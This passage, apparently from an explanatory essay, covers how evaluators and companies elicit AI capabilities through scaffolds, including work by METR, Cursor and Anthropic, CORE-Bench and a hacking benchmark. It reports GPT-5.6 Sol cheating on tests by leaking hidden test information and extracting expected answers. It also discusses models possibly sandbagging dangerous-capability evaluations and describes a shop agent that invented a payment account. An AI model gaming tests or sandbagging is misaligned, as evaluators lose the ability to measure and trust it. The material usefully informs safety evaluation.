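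It also turned out to be easy to make a scaffold worse. METR tried two open-source agents, AutoGPT and a version of ReAct built with the LangChain software library, on the same model. Both did noticeably worse than the basic scaffold, although the researchers had already adapted them. ReAct had performed very poorly until they added their own code for cutting off long outputs and stopping commands that ran too long. A team that had begun with either agent and ended with METR's best scaffold would have reported a larger gain from elicitation, simply because it started lower. (METR left out some stronger published agents because they rely on submitting several answers and getting feedback on each, which its tasks did not allow.)

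METR gave reasons why its estimates could be too high or too low. They may be too high because the researchers chose tasks that seemed neither too easy nor too hard for these agents. For some task families, they first ran an agent built on GPT-4 Turbo and kept the family only if that agent solved something. This selection exaggerates differences between agents of about that strength. The researchers also spent only a day or two on prompts for the raw model, so some of the 25-point gap between it and the June version may reflect poor prompting.

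Other parts of the design could have made the estimates too low. OpenAI probably trained GPT-4 more for coding and answering questions than for dangerous tasks, so there may have been more easy improvements left to find on the dangerous tasks. METR could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's public service, which offered a single method and probably adjusted only part of the model. METR also didn't try obvious techniques such as training the model on recordings of people doing the tasks.

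The comparison with GPT-3.5 Turbo is weakened because METR developed its techniques mainly on GPT-4 and then applied them to the older model. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have scored higher if it had received as much attention. The gap between the generations would then have been smaller, and METR's 8 points would have been a larger share of it.

### Two weeks with o1-preview

Later in 2024 OpenAI introduced o1-preview and o1-mini, which it had trained to reason at length before answering. According to OpenAI's *o1 System Card*, METR received an early version of o1-preview on 26 August, o1-mini on 28 August and o1-preview itself on 3 September, and had to finish by 9 September. METR therefore had two weeks with the early version, about half the time that now counts as appropriate under the EU's code of practice, and less than a week with o1-preview itself.

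In METR's basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than public models. It struggled to use its tools and to respond when a command produced an unexpected result. But it seemed better than public models at writing code in one step, making sensible plans and correcting someone else's work. METR therefore built a scaffold in which o1-preview advised other models and the agent chose among several options at each step. The new agent performed about as well as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the best public model at the time, did in the basic scaffold.

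If METR had stopped after the first run, it would have reported that OpenAI's new model, o1-preview, was a weaker agent than its competitors. Nothing in the GPT-4 study would have led METR to suspect a mistake, since the most careful scaffolding there had added only 8 points. The first run probably underrated o1-preview because METR had developed its scaffold on models that acted in short steps, and o1-preview had learned to work differently. The changes that helped o1-preview had smaller and mixed effects on other models, which fits this explanation better than a general flaw in the old scaffold.

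Other models did part of the work, so the improved score measures what someone could achieve with o1-preview as an adviser. That is relevant to a safety test, but the score doesn't show how well o1-preview would have done alone.

METR also gave the new agent seven difficult AI research tasks, and it made real progress on two. It did somewhat worse than the best public model, though slow responses from OpenAI's servers made the comparison imprecise.

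METR declined to put an upper limit on what either model could do, because a small amount of work on the scaffold had produced a substantial gain and many of the remaining failures looked fixable. METR judged that only a small proportion of o1-preview's failures reflected fundamental limitations, and expected that more compute or a little fine-tuning would improve the results.

This is the main danger of short access before release. An evaluator can run an existing test suite on a new model in a few days, but it takes longer to find out that the scaffold doesn't suit the model, build another and read the new failures. How much longer is hard to predict when the developer has changed how it trains its models, and evaluators also know least about those models. METR found a better scaffold in its two weeks of access, but didn't have time to find out where the gains would stop.

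### The full o1 model

METR had much the same experience with o1 itself, testing an earlier version before the December 2024 release. In the basic scaffold, o1 again appeared to do worse than a public model. In a tailored scaffold, where the agent chose among six options at each step, it did better than Claude 3.5 Sonnet and about as well as people who had two hours per task. OpenAI's *o1 System Card* (2024) reports these results, comparing o1 in its tailored scaffold with Sonnet in the basic one. That comparison is reasonable for judging how much o1 could do, but it doesn't show whether Sonnet would have kept its lead if METR had tailored a scaffold to it too.

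METR estimated that, even in the tailored scaffold, around 70% of o1's failures were probably spurious and didn't reflect real limits on its ability. Some happened because o1 used the tools incorrectly. METR didn't know which tool-call formats OpenAI had trained the model to use, so it couldn't easily match them.

A failure rate like this leaves a wide range of possible scores. Take a hypothetical model that solves 40 of 100 tasks. At this rate, 42 of its 60 failures would be spurious, so it solved 40 of the 58 tasks unaffected by spurious problems, or 69%. If it did equally well on the other 42 once the problems were fixed, its score would rise from 40 to 69. Counting every spurious failure as a success would raise it to 82. Even 69 could be too high if spurious problems are more common on long tasks, which the model would have been less likely to solve anyway.

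METR also saw signs of ability in o1 that its total score did not capture. The model succeeded at a task in which the agent must work out the hidden rules of a complex environment by experimenting, which METR had never seen a public model do.

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper by METR staff, reports that o1 and the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet each received around two to three engineer-weeks of development. All the other models in the paper used the same scaffolds with at most minor changes. The team developed its scaffolds on separate tasks.

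The paper introduced the time horizon in the form METR still uses. The researchers time skilled people on each task, run the models on the same tasks, and fit a curve to the results:

*p* = σ(β(log *h* − log *t*))

Here *p* is the chance that the model succeeds, *t* is the time the task takes people, and σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1. Fitting the curve gives β, which sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer, and *h*, the time horizon. When *t* equals *h*, the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The horizon for o1 was about 39 minutes, compared with 18 for the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 9 for GPT-4o.

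Kwa and colleagues found that the best models' horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. They described their horizons as a reasonable lower bound and warned that some models could probably do better. How much this affects the trend depends on whether all the models were under-elicited to the same extent. If better set-ups would have doubled every horizon, models would have reached each level about seven months earlier, but horizons would have grown at the same rate. Uneven effort is a bigger problem, because a model that received three weeks of work may have a longer horizon than neighbouring models partly for that reason.

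The researchers also read 32 of o1's failed runs. In half of them, the model gave up early and submitted either nonsense or an answer it hadn't checked. Some of these failures may have been spurious even after weeks of work on the set-up, although Kwa and colleagues suggest that o1 may have given up so often because the tasks it failed were harder. GPT-4 more often repeated an action that had already failed. It did so in 12 of the 31 failed runs they examined, compared with two of o1's 32.

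### How Triframe chooses an action

The scaffold that METR used for o1 in the paper is called Triframe. Most of the other models ran in a simpler one, Modular, which executes whatever single command the model writes, much as the ReAct scaffold does. Triframe puts several stages between the model's first idea and the command that the scaffold executes:

1. The model writes a plan for the next step.
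2. It proposes three actions that follow the plan, and three more without using the plan, so that a bad plan doesn't spoil all six.
3. It rates each of the six actions twice, on a scale from −2 to 2.
4. The scaffold averages the two ratings and executes the action with the highest average.

Suppose the task is to speed up a slow program, and the plan is to measure which part takes longest. One of the six actions might run a tool that measures this, while another might rewrite the main loop straight away. If the measurement gets ratings of 2 and 1 and the rewrite gets 2 and −1, the scaffold runs the measurement because its average is higher (1.5 against 0.5). Generating the rewrite uses some tokens but does no damage, because the scaffold never executes it.

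METR's best GPT-4 agent also chose among candidate actions, but METR needed thousands of human ratings to train the model that picked them. In Triframe, the model rates its own proposals, so evaluators can use the scaffold on a new model immediately. Triframe works only as well as the model can judge its own ideas. METR originally developed it for o1-preview, which it perhaps suited because that model had seemed better at giving advice than at taking actions.

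### Product scaffolds against METR's own

By 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI were selling their own programming scaffolds, Claude Code and Codex. Each company had optimised its scaffold for its own models, whereas METR used general scaffolds that it hadn't tuned to any one model family. Readers began to ask whether this made METR's time-horizon estimates too low.

In late 2025, METR compared three scaffolds for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model. In METR's own scaffold, the model had a time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, slightly longer than GPT-5's 2 hours 17 minutes. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the estimate was below an hour. A simple scaffold that automatically condensed earlier text seemed to do worse than METR's. Technical problems prevented METR from using exactly the same tasks for all three, so it treated the comparison as preliminary. It suspected that OpenAI had designed Codex for a different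 kind of work.

A model can complete some tasks that are much longer than its 50% horizon. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of about 30 minutes, meaning that it solved tasks of that length four times out of five. The 50% and 80% horizons together determine the steepness of METR's curve, which predicts a success rate of about 29% on tasks that take people eight hours. A scaffold that helps mainly with long tasks may therefore add useful ability that the 50% horizon captures poorly.

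METR gave this model up to 32 million tokens per task, the most it had yet allowed, partly because OpenAI's interface made its scaffold use more tokens for each action. Performance improved only modestly beyond 5 million tokens. METR also excluded seven tasks that it thought were broken or ambiguous, which raised the horizon by 28%, to 3 hours 28 minutes. GPT-5's horizon rose by the same proportion. METR warned that this procedure biases the results upwards, because it had looked for broken tasks only among the failures.

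When METR evaluated GPT-5, it had a better relationship with OpenAI than it had during the o1 evaluation. OpenAI assured METR that it had shared any elicitation technique or internal tool known to improve performance drastically. METR had not verified this independently, but the assurance made an undisclosed tool format a less likely cause of failure.

In February 2026 a researcher at METR compared scaffolds more carefully. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in its ReAct scaffold and GPT-5 in Triframe. The researcher ran Opus 4.5 in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex. Codex is a simple loop like ReAct, with a more sophisticated tool for editing files. In Claude Code, the model can also start copies of itself to search through code or plan its next steps. Both come with much longer instructions than METR's scaffolds, including advice to keep a to-do list on long tasks.

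The researcher made small changes to both products so that they would show the model how many tokens it had left and retry requests to the developer's servers that took too long. After the runs, the researcher checked for technical faults by reading transcripts from tasks on which a product scaffold had done much worse than METR's. Some correct answers had failed because the marking code rejected extra spaces or line breaks, so the researcher marked them again. The researcher also used an AI system to search all the runs for cheating and reviewed those it flagged. The check for faults covered only tasks on which the products had done much worse, so if anything it favoured them.

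To compare two scaffolds, METR uses a bootstrap, which estimates how much a result depends on the particular tasks and runs in the test. METR draws a new set at random from the original results, so that some appear several times and others not at all. It then recalculates each scaffold's time horizon, records which is longer, and repeats the process many times. A clearly better scaffold would have the longer horizon in nearly every sample.

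| Model | METR's scaffold | Product scaffold | Samples in which the product won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | ReAct | Claude Code | 50.7% |
| GPT-5 | Triframe | Codex | 14.5% |

For Opus 4.5 the result was a tie. For GPT-5 the results favoured Triframe, but the difference was not statistically significant. These percentages show which scaffold came out ahead, not by how much. A share near 50% could mean that the two scaffolds are equally good or that the test is too noisy to separate them. The check is therefore stronger evidence against a large advantage for the products than against a small one.

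METR also had preliminary results with its two scaffolds swapped between the models. Opus 4.5 seemed to do better in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe, so an evaluator who used one scaffold for both would probably have under-elicited one of them. Claude Code and Codex were therefore compared with the better of two METR scaffolds, which puts the products at a slight disadvantage, particularly if luck helped decide which METR scaffold looked better.

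### What went wrong in Claude Code and Codex

The lack of a user may explain why the products did not do better. The transcripts show that GPT-5 in Codex ended many runs with a short report and an offer of further help. People who use these tools usually check the work and reply, and the researcher thought that GPT-5 might perform less well without such a conversation.

Opus 4.5 in Claude Code sometimes followed its to-do list too rigidly. In one run it wrote a four-step plan, found at the fourth step that its solution was poor, and submitted it anyway. The researcher guessed that the model tended to avoid going back over items it had already ticked off. In another task, the agent could query an unknown function only a limited number of times. In several runs, Opus 4.5 wasted most of its queries on an automated script that didn't print the results.

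A few more lines of instructions could probably fix a faulty script or an unhelpful to-do list. The researcher accepted that small changes, such as telling the agents not to give up early, might moderately improve both products. METR had worked far more on its own scaffolds for tasks of this kind. The check therefore compares the products nearly as sold, and someone who spent a week adapting Claude Code might get a better result.

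The token budget may also have limited the agents' performance. Opus 4.5 had 8 million tokens per task and GPT-5 had 16 million, whichever scaffold they used. The researcher plotted how each agent's horizon grew with the tokens it had used, counting unfinished runs as failures. The curve for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code was still rising near the limit. But a second run with 32 million tokens barely changed the preliminary estimate, so the limit was probably not reducing Claude Code's performance.

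The test used GPT-5 rather than GPT-5-Codex, a version that OpenAI made for its Codex product and that might use Codex much better. The researcher thought this plausible but doubted that switching models would more than double the time horizon. Even a somewhat smaller increase could matter near a danger threshold.

METR had also seen no major improvement in earlier trials of Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Opus 4. The results across these models make it hard to argue that METR's horizons are far too low merely because it uses its own scaffolds. A product scaffold could still bring large gains on other work, as Claude Code did on CORE-Bench, the next case.

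The choice of tasks also affects the horizon. In January 2026 METR (2026) expanded its suite from 170 tasks to 228, increased the number that take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31, and changed the software it runs them on. Its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55% and its estimate for Opus 4.5 by 11%. Both increases are large enough that a reader comparing horizons from before and after the change could easily attribute them to a better scaffold.

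### GPT-5.6 Sol and the scoring of cheats

The assumption that evaluators can recognize a success, which everything so far relies on, failed in METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, published in June 2026 (METR, 2026). OpenAI gave METR better access than in 2024, including the model's unedited written reasoning, a "railfree" version of the model, and a guide for outside testers on setting up Codex. But METR detected cheating more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold.

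METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a method the task forbids. In some runs, Sol's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests used for marking. In another task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

METR normally marks such runs as failures. It also calculated the horizon in two other ways.

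| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | over 270 hours | not given |

Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn't measure it* reports that Sol was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos when cheating was marked as failure. When cheating was marked as success, Sol could complete, half of the time, tasks that would take a human nearly seven weeks of full-time work. METR regarded none of the three figures as a robust measurement.

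Suppose a model attempts ten long tasks, solves three honestly, cheats on four and fails the other three. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 70% if it counts as success, and 50% if the four cheating runs are left out. The effect on the horizon is much greater than these percentages suggest, because METR has few tasks longer than a day and must extend the curve far beyond them. For Sol, leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks, which helps explain why the upper end of its interval is 11,400 hours, more than five years of full-time work.

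Each way of scoring the runs where the model cheated also assumes something about how it would have done if it had been unable to cheat. Counting the runs as failures assumes it would have failed every time. This keeps the score a lower bound, but penalises a model that takes a shortcut on a task it could have solved. Counting them as successes assumes it would have succeeded every time. Leaving them out assumes it would have done about as well on those tasks as on similar ones where it didn't cheat, which will overestimate the model if it cheats mainly when it is stuck.

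Counting GPT-5.1-Codex-Max's cheating as success raised its time horizon by a factor of only 1.4, from 2 hours 42 minutes to 3 hours 50 minutes. Doing the same for Sol, about seven months later, raised its time horizon by a factor of about 24.

Harder elicitation is likely to make this problem worse. Telling a model to keep trying and giving it more tokens and attempts increases its chances of finding an honest solution, but also of finding a flaw in the test to exploit. If a model cheats successfully in 10% of independent attempts, at least one of ten attempts will contain a cheat about 65% of the time. Keeping the highest-scoring attempt will then tend to select the cheat. Choosing among candidate actions could have a similar effect if the judge rates an action by how much it will raise the score.

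METR believes that the scaffold's prompts and the exact wording of a task also affect how often a model cheats. Telling the model to get the highest score by any means might produce more successes but make them less informative. A clear rule against exploiting the test might lead the model to solve some tasks honestly, which would be good elicitation even if the total score fell. Evaluators could also fix the loopholes they find and run the tasks again, but a capable model may find new ones.

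METR instead based its conclusion about Sol on benchmark results that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, which suggested that the model was not significantly beyond the best existing systems at software and research work. METR did not believe that Sol could fully automate AI research or that it reached OpenAI's critical threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication, and METR cautioned readers against treating the evaluation as robust formal oversight. As of early October 2026, METR appears not to have published a time horizon for a newer model.

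## How companies tune a model for their own work

A company that adopts a new model does much of the same work as METR's evaluators. Suppose an insurer wants a model to sort claim letters. Its staff collect 60 old letters they know how to handle, and the model sorts 41 of them correctly. The staff read the 19 failures and find that the model couldn't open scanned attachments in eight cases and applied last year's rules in six. They add a tool that reads scans, put the current rules in the prompt and run the letters again. Once the score is good enough, they try the set-up on new letters and then on live ones. When the next model comes out, they repeat the exercise, and some of the old instructions may be unnecessary or even harmful.

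The insurer is invented, but Cursor and Anthropic have both described real cases in some detail.

### Cursor's scaffold for each new model

Cursor makes a programming tool that runs on models from several developers. According to Heule and Katz, in *Continually improving our agent harness*, the company often gets a new model before release and spends weeks fitting its scaffold to that model. The team starts from the scaffold of the most similar model it already supports. It runs its own benchmark to find out where the new model goes wrong, has colleagues use the model in their work, changes the scaffold and repeats the process.

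Cursor built its own tests because public benchmark scores no longer matched developers' opinions of the models. This explanation comes from *Working at the frontier*, a customer profile in which Anthropic also promotes its Claude Fable 5.

Some of the changes follow from how a developer trained its model. OpenAI trained its models to edit files by writing a patch, a list of lines to add and remove, while Anthropic trained its models to replace one string of text with another. Either model can use either method, but Heule and Katz say the unfamiliar one takes extra reasoning and leads to more mistakes. Cursor therefore gives each model the format used in its training. METR didn't have this information when it tested o1 and struggled to match the model's tool format.

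OpenAI helped Cursor (2025) adapt its scaffold to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which METR also tested. The model had learned to do most things through the command line, so Cursor renamed its own tools to resemble familiar commands. The model rarely used Cursor's tool for finding errors in code until Cursor specified in the prompt exactly when to use it. Cursor also deleted all instructions about talking to the user during a task, which the model could not do, and found that the final code improved.

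Cursor had told the model not to waste tokens, and it sometimes abandoned ambitious tasks as not worth the tokens. An evaluator who reads only the scores could easily mistake this for a lack of ability.

OpenAI's models write private reasoning between tool calls, which the scaffold has to pass back to them at the next step. When Cursor left this reasoning out, GPT-5-Codex's performance on Cursor's own benchmark dropped by 30%, the largest effect the company reports. OpenAI had found a drop of only 3% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench, a public benchmark of real software problems. The models and the tasks both differ, so either or both could explain the larger drop.

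Tuning can also mean removing parts of the scaffold. In late 2024, Cursor's scaffold showed the model any errors after every edit, gave it more of a file when it asked for too few lines, and limited how many tools it could call in one turn. Heule and Katz say most of these features are gone because newer models are better at finding the information they need. An evaluator who keeps an old scaffold for comparison may therefore be limiting a new model's performance with help it no longer needs.

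All of these figures except OpenAI's 3% come from Cursor, which sells the scaffold it is praising. Cursor says a model becomes noticeably faster and smarter once the scaffold is tuned to it, but gives no overall scores from before and after tuning.

### A shop run by a model

In early 2025 Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for payment. The model chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers through a workplace chat service. It could search the web, keep notes, and email people at Andon Labs, who restocked the shop and acted as its wholesaler.

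The shop lost money. The model was good at finding suppliers for unusual requests, but it quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost and sold them at a loss. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs $15 online. For a time it told customers to pay into an account it had made up. Customers also talked it into discounts. One of them questioned the point of a staff discount when almost all the customers were staff. The model then announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

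Anthropic thought many of these failures very likely came from a lack of careful prompts and easy-to-use tools, which is much how METR would interpret them. It suggested firmer instructions, better search and software for keeping track of customers.

A second phase put these suggestions into practice. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the shopkeeper now had the customer software, a web browser for comparing suppliers, and a stock list that always showed what it had paid for each item. It could also collect payment before placing an order. New instructions made it check prices and delivery times with its research tools before it answered a request.

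Loss-making weeks became rare, and the business expanded to New York and London. Anthropic counts the compulsory checks among the most effective changes. The checks raised prices and lengthened waiting times, but made both more realistic.

Anthropic also added a second agent as chief executive, to set targets and stop the giveaways. The change seems to have helped little. Discounts fell by about 80%, but refunds tripled and store credits doubled, and the new agent approved requests for lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused them. It ran on the same model as the shopkeeper and shared many of its weaknesses. A third agent, which designed and sold custom merchandise, did better, perhaps because its job was clearly separate.

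It is unclear how much of the improvement came from better tools and instructions, because Anthropic also replaced Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and kept changing the set-up. The customers, who were Anthropic's own staff, had also begun to tire of haggling. A cleaner test would run the old model with the new tools and the new model with the old tools.

The agents still needed people to catch their mistakes. They were ready to agree in advance on a price for a large order of onions until a staff member told them that a 1958 US law bans such contracts.

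### CORE-Bench in two scaffolds

CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research, allows a more direct comparison because its developers tried the same models in two scaffolds. Opus 4.5's score rose from 42% to 95%. Anthropic didn't say how much of the increase came from the scaffold, but the developers give a breakdown in *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)*, a December 2025 post.

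The 42% came from CORE-Agent, a general scaffold that the developers had built to compare many models under the same conditions. Nicholas Carlini, the Anthropic researcher who questioned the result, sent them a scaffold based on Claude Code, with which the model scored 78%. He had also found faults in the marking. After checking his findings, the developers accepted eight answers that the automatic marking had rejected and removed a task whose data was no longer online, which raised the score to 95%. The scaffold accounts for 36 of the 53 points gained, and the corrections for the other 17.

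Opus 4.5 was also cheaper to run in Claude Code, at about $87 (*Claude Code*) compared with about $169 in CORE-Agent (*Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)*), according to the benchmark's leaderboard. But Claude Code didn't help every model.

| Model | CORE-Agent (% solved) | Claude Code (% solved) |
|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4 | 33 | 47 |
| Opus 4.1 | 51 | 42 |
| Sonnet 4.5 | 44 | 62 |
| Opus 4.5 | 42 | 78 |

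The developers weren't sure why Opus 4.5 gained so much. Anthropic may have tuned its newer models to work well in Claude Code, or CORE-Agent's detailed instructions may have helped weaker models and hindered stronger ones. The second explanation would fit Cursor's experience with its old guardrails.

The marking errors went unnoticed at first because the best agents solved only about 20% of the tasks when the benchmark was new. Opus 4.5 often reached a correct answer by a slightly different method than expected, and the automatic marking rejected it. Better elicitation can expose faults in a test that weaker set-ups don't get far enough to reveal.

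In June 2026 the same group published a much more thorough check, *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), which found errors or shortcuts in 31 of the 45 original tasks. One task asked for the label of a blue line in a chart, which an agent could guess from the order in which the plotting software assigns colours. The researchers removed 16 tasks, edited 15 and added ten, leaving 39. They then ran three models in CORE-Agent, in the scaffold sold by each model's developer, and in OpenCode, an open-source alternative.

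| Model | CORE-Agent (% solved) | Developer's scaffold (% solved) | OpenCode (% solved) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 82.1 | 89.7 (Claude Code) | 82.1 |
| Opus 4.6 | 100 | 92.3 (Claude Code) | 82.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 51.3 | 94.9 (Codex) | 84.6 |

Opus 4.5's advantage in Claude Code had shrunk from 36 points to fewer than eight. The remaining gap was three tasks, which could easily be chance, and Opus 4.6 did better in CORE-Agent by three tasks. Opus 4.5 also used extended reasoning only in Claude Code, which favours that setup, but Claude Code had 45 minutes per task, compared with five hours for CORE-Agent. Five of the seven failures in Claude Code were timeouts, and in at least two of these the model had already worked out the right answer.

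These results are much closer to METR's finding that Opus 4.5 did about equally well in Claude Code and in METR's ReAct scaffold. METR compared Claude Code with whichever of its own two scaffolds worked better with that model, whereas CORE-Agent had to work with every model. A product scaffold can easily beat a scaffold that suits the model badly and still not beat one that suits it well.

A model can score much lower in a scaffold that doesn't suit it. With the same reasoning setting, GPT-5.4 solved 20 of the 39 tasks in CORE-Agent and 37 in Codex. In one task, the links to the data in CORE-Agent's workspace pointed to a folder that didn't exist. GPT-5.4 left them broken, searched the web for the published result and submitted a number from the wrong experiment. METR would count a broken link as a spurious failure. Opus 4.6 encountered a similar fault in CORE-Agent but fixed the links and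 solved the task, so the two models' scores there partly reflect how well they cope with a faulty set-up.

Nadgir and colleagues also traced failures to the way agents repaired code. Agents succeeded 95% of the time when they found the cause of a problem and fixed it directly, but only 68% of the time when they gave up on the original code and wrote their own. Agents in Codex used direct fixes in 82% of cases, compared with 49% in CORE-Agent. Agents may rewrite code more often when problems are harder, but the difference in success was about the same on the 26 tasks where agents had tried both approaches.

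Even a company's own scaffold can get worse for a particular model. GPT-5.1 was about 40% more accurate in an older version of Codex than in a newer one. In the newer version, it ran fewer commands and wrote a quarter as much text. A result reported for "GPT-5.1 in Codex" is therefore incomplete without the Codex version number.

### Where the two practices differ

| | Testing for dangerous abilities | Tuning a product |
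|---|---|---|
| Aim | The highest success rate that others could reach | Enough success at an acceptable cost and speed |
| Human help during the task | Usually none | Users correct and redirect the model |
| Feedback | Fixed tasks with known answers | A benchmark, then the behaviour of users |
| Time | Often a few weeks before release | Weeks before release, and as long as the product sells |
| Stopping rule | No other team could quickly and predictably do better | Good enough to ship, with further gains not worth the cost |

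An evaluator and a company could choose different set-ups from the same results. Suppose an elaborate set-up solves 90% of tasks at $4 each, a simple one solves 84% at $0.40 each, and a person can repair any failure for $10. On 1,000 tasks, the elaborate set-up costs $4,000 to run and $1,000 in repairs, while the simple one costs $400 and $1,600. The company would save $3,000 by choosing the simple one, and would switch to the elaborate one only if each repair cost more than $60. An evaluator would report the 90%, because someone planning an attack may need only one success and may be willing to pay for it. Heule and Katz describe a similar choice at Cursor, which tried a more expensive model for summarising earlier text and dropped it because the agent barely improved.

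Human help can also make the same model look more capable. In a study by Nadgir and colleagues, five of the researchers reproduced results from 20 papers, sometimes with GPT-5.4 in Codex and sometimes without any AI. The agent needed no help in 19 of its 25 sessions. In the other six, people gave help ranging from a small suggestion to a complete change of direction. All 25 sessions finished within the three-hour limit, but some of those six might have counted as failures in a test without human help.

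Cursor gets feedback that evaluators rarely have. It gives different versions of the scaffold to different users and measures what share of the agent's code is still in place after a fixed time. It also has a language model read users' replies for signs of satisfaction, such as moving on to the next feature, or dissatisfaction, such as pasting in an error message. These signals are less exact than an answer key, since people sometimes keep bad code, but they come from new tasks every day. Cursor would therefore probably notice fairly quickly if it had overfitted a scaffold to its own benchmark.

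A company with a badly tuned product hears complaints or loses customers, but evaluators who under-elicit a model get no such warning. If a weak set-up leads them to call a model safe, they may discover the mistake only when somebody else builds a better set-up. They also have to guess which tasks that person will attempt, whereas a company mostly knows what its customers want.

Companies sometimes deliberately limit a model, so the set-up that sells best may not bring out the most ability. GPT-5.1-Codex-Max would occasionally write a short program to make a difficult edit. Cursor called such programs powerful but steered the model towards the company's own editing tools, which are safer and more convenient for users. A company may also want the model to refuse certain requests, while an evaluator of dangerous abilities treats refusals as an obstacle to remove.

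A product team can also usually assume that the model is trying. Beth Barnes, METR's founder, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that evaluators can't assume this once a model reasons at length out of their sight. The model might recognise a test of dangerous abilities and sandbag, meaning deliberately do badly. She didn't think this very likely, but the test would give the same result whether the model lacked the abilities or was hiding them. In her view, evaluations exist to catch a new model that is unexpectedly capable, so an evaluation that would miss such a model has little point.

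Barnes also questioned the usual timing, and would have developers test their existing models before they commit to training a bigger one, because once a dangerous model has been trained, thieves can steal it and staff can misuse it. A company tuning a product doesn't have this reason to start early.

### The dispute over untapped ability

In 2025 researchers argued online about how much ability remained to be drawn out of existing models. One of them, who had studied open-source models at the AI company Conjecture, thought there was a lot and that safety policies failed to allow for it. Companies were racing to build the next model instead of finding out what the last one could do. People discovered most of GPT-3's abilities only after its release, and in three years they will presumably know far more about using today's models. Unless evaluators are better at elicitation than all the engineers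 who work on a model in the years after the test, a model may already be well past a danger threshold when a test first shows that it has reached it.

Others cited products as evidence for this side. One participant guessed that at least ten times as much work had gone into Claude Code's scaffold as into that of Vending-Bench, Andon Labs' simulated version of the shop. This participant had seen far fewer careless mistakes when using Claude Code, and also cited Anthropic's view that better prompts and tools would have prevented many of the real shop's failures.

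Critics replied that developers already bring out most of a model's accessible ability through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks during training. They cited Claude Opus 4, which scored 67% on SWE-bench with little more than a command line, not far below its best score of 74%. They also cited METR's GPT-4 study, in which OpenAI's post-training added 25 points and METR's scaffolds added only eight. One critic doubted that the best scaffold of the next three years would help more than waiting six months for a better model.

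One of the critics conceded that models might still be under-elicited on messy work whose results are hard to check, because reinforcement learning covers such work less well. The critic also thought that enormous spending on computing might get a model to do what newer models would do 6 to 12 months later. Another critic had taken the rise of reasoning models as evidence that earlier post-training left some ability unused, but was unsure how much remained.

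Results on the corrected CORE-Bench have since supported both sides. In CORE-Agent, replacing Opus 4.5 with Opus 4.6, released about three months later, added 18 points, whereas moving Opus 4.5 to Claude Code added fewer than eight. That supports waiting for the next model. For OpenAI's models, the scaffold mattered far more. GPT-5.4 gained 44 points when it moved from CORE-Agent to Codex, but within Codex it scored only ten points higher than GPT-5.

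Nadgir and colleagues also found that Opus 4.5 solved every task in at least one of the three scaffolds, but never more than 90% in any single one. This may reflect untapped ability, but luck could also produce the same pattern. If failures were random and independent, the chance of failing a given task in all three scaffolds would be 0.179 × 0.103 × 0.179, or about 0.3%, and the model would probably solve all 39 tasks at least once. CORE-Agent and OpenCode had different outcomes on 12 tasks, and chance alone would produce about 11 or 12 such differences. Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the failures won't have been entirely random, but repeated runs in each scaffold would be needed to measure how much the choice of scaffold mattered.

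The argument for waiting for the next model is also more useful to a company than to an evaluator. A company can buy the next model instead of tuning its current one, but someone who wants to misuse a model can do both, and an open-weight model stays available after better ones are released. Evaluators therefore still need to know how large the elicitation gap is in the current model, even if the next one brings a larger gain.

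One critic suggested testing whether the best models of 6, 12 or 18 months ago could match today's with the best possible elicitation. METR's GPT-4 study came close, since the model was a year old, and the small gain it found supports the critics. But the study covered only one model and mostly tasks with clear answers. Nobody seems to have tested an old model this way on work as open-ended as running a shop.

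## One hacking benchmark tested by three teams, from 29% to 95%

InterCode-CTF is a set of 100 capture-the-flag puzzles from picoCTF, a practice site for high-school students. For each puzzle, the model gets a short description and a command line on a simulated computer, and has to find the hidden flag. When researchers released the benchmark in 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of the puzzles. In 2024, three other teams published success rates of 29%, 72% and 95%. Palisade Research, which studies the hacking abilities of AI systems, reported the 95% and concluded that the earlier teams had missed much of what the models could do.

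### Three results in nine months

In March 2024 Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported that Gemini 1.0 had solved 24 of 81 puzzles, and suggested that its hacking ability was low. According to *Countering Autonomous Cyber Threats* (2024), the largest version of Gemini 1.0 did only slightly better than an open-source model. In September Talor Abramovich and colleagues introduced EnIGMA, a scaffold with new tools for working inside interactive programs. It solved 72 of 100 puzzles. In December *Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) reported that Palisade had solved 81 of 85.

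| | DeepMind | EnIGMA | Palisade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gemini 1.0 | Not given in Palisade's comparison | GPT-4o, with o1-preview for planning |
| Scaffold and tools | "Somewhat similar" to Palisade's, in Palisade's words | Elaborate, with interactive tools | ReAct with a planning step, extra software, no interactive tools |
| Attempts per task | Not given in Palisade's comparison | One | Five |
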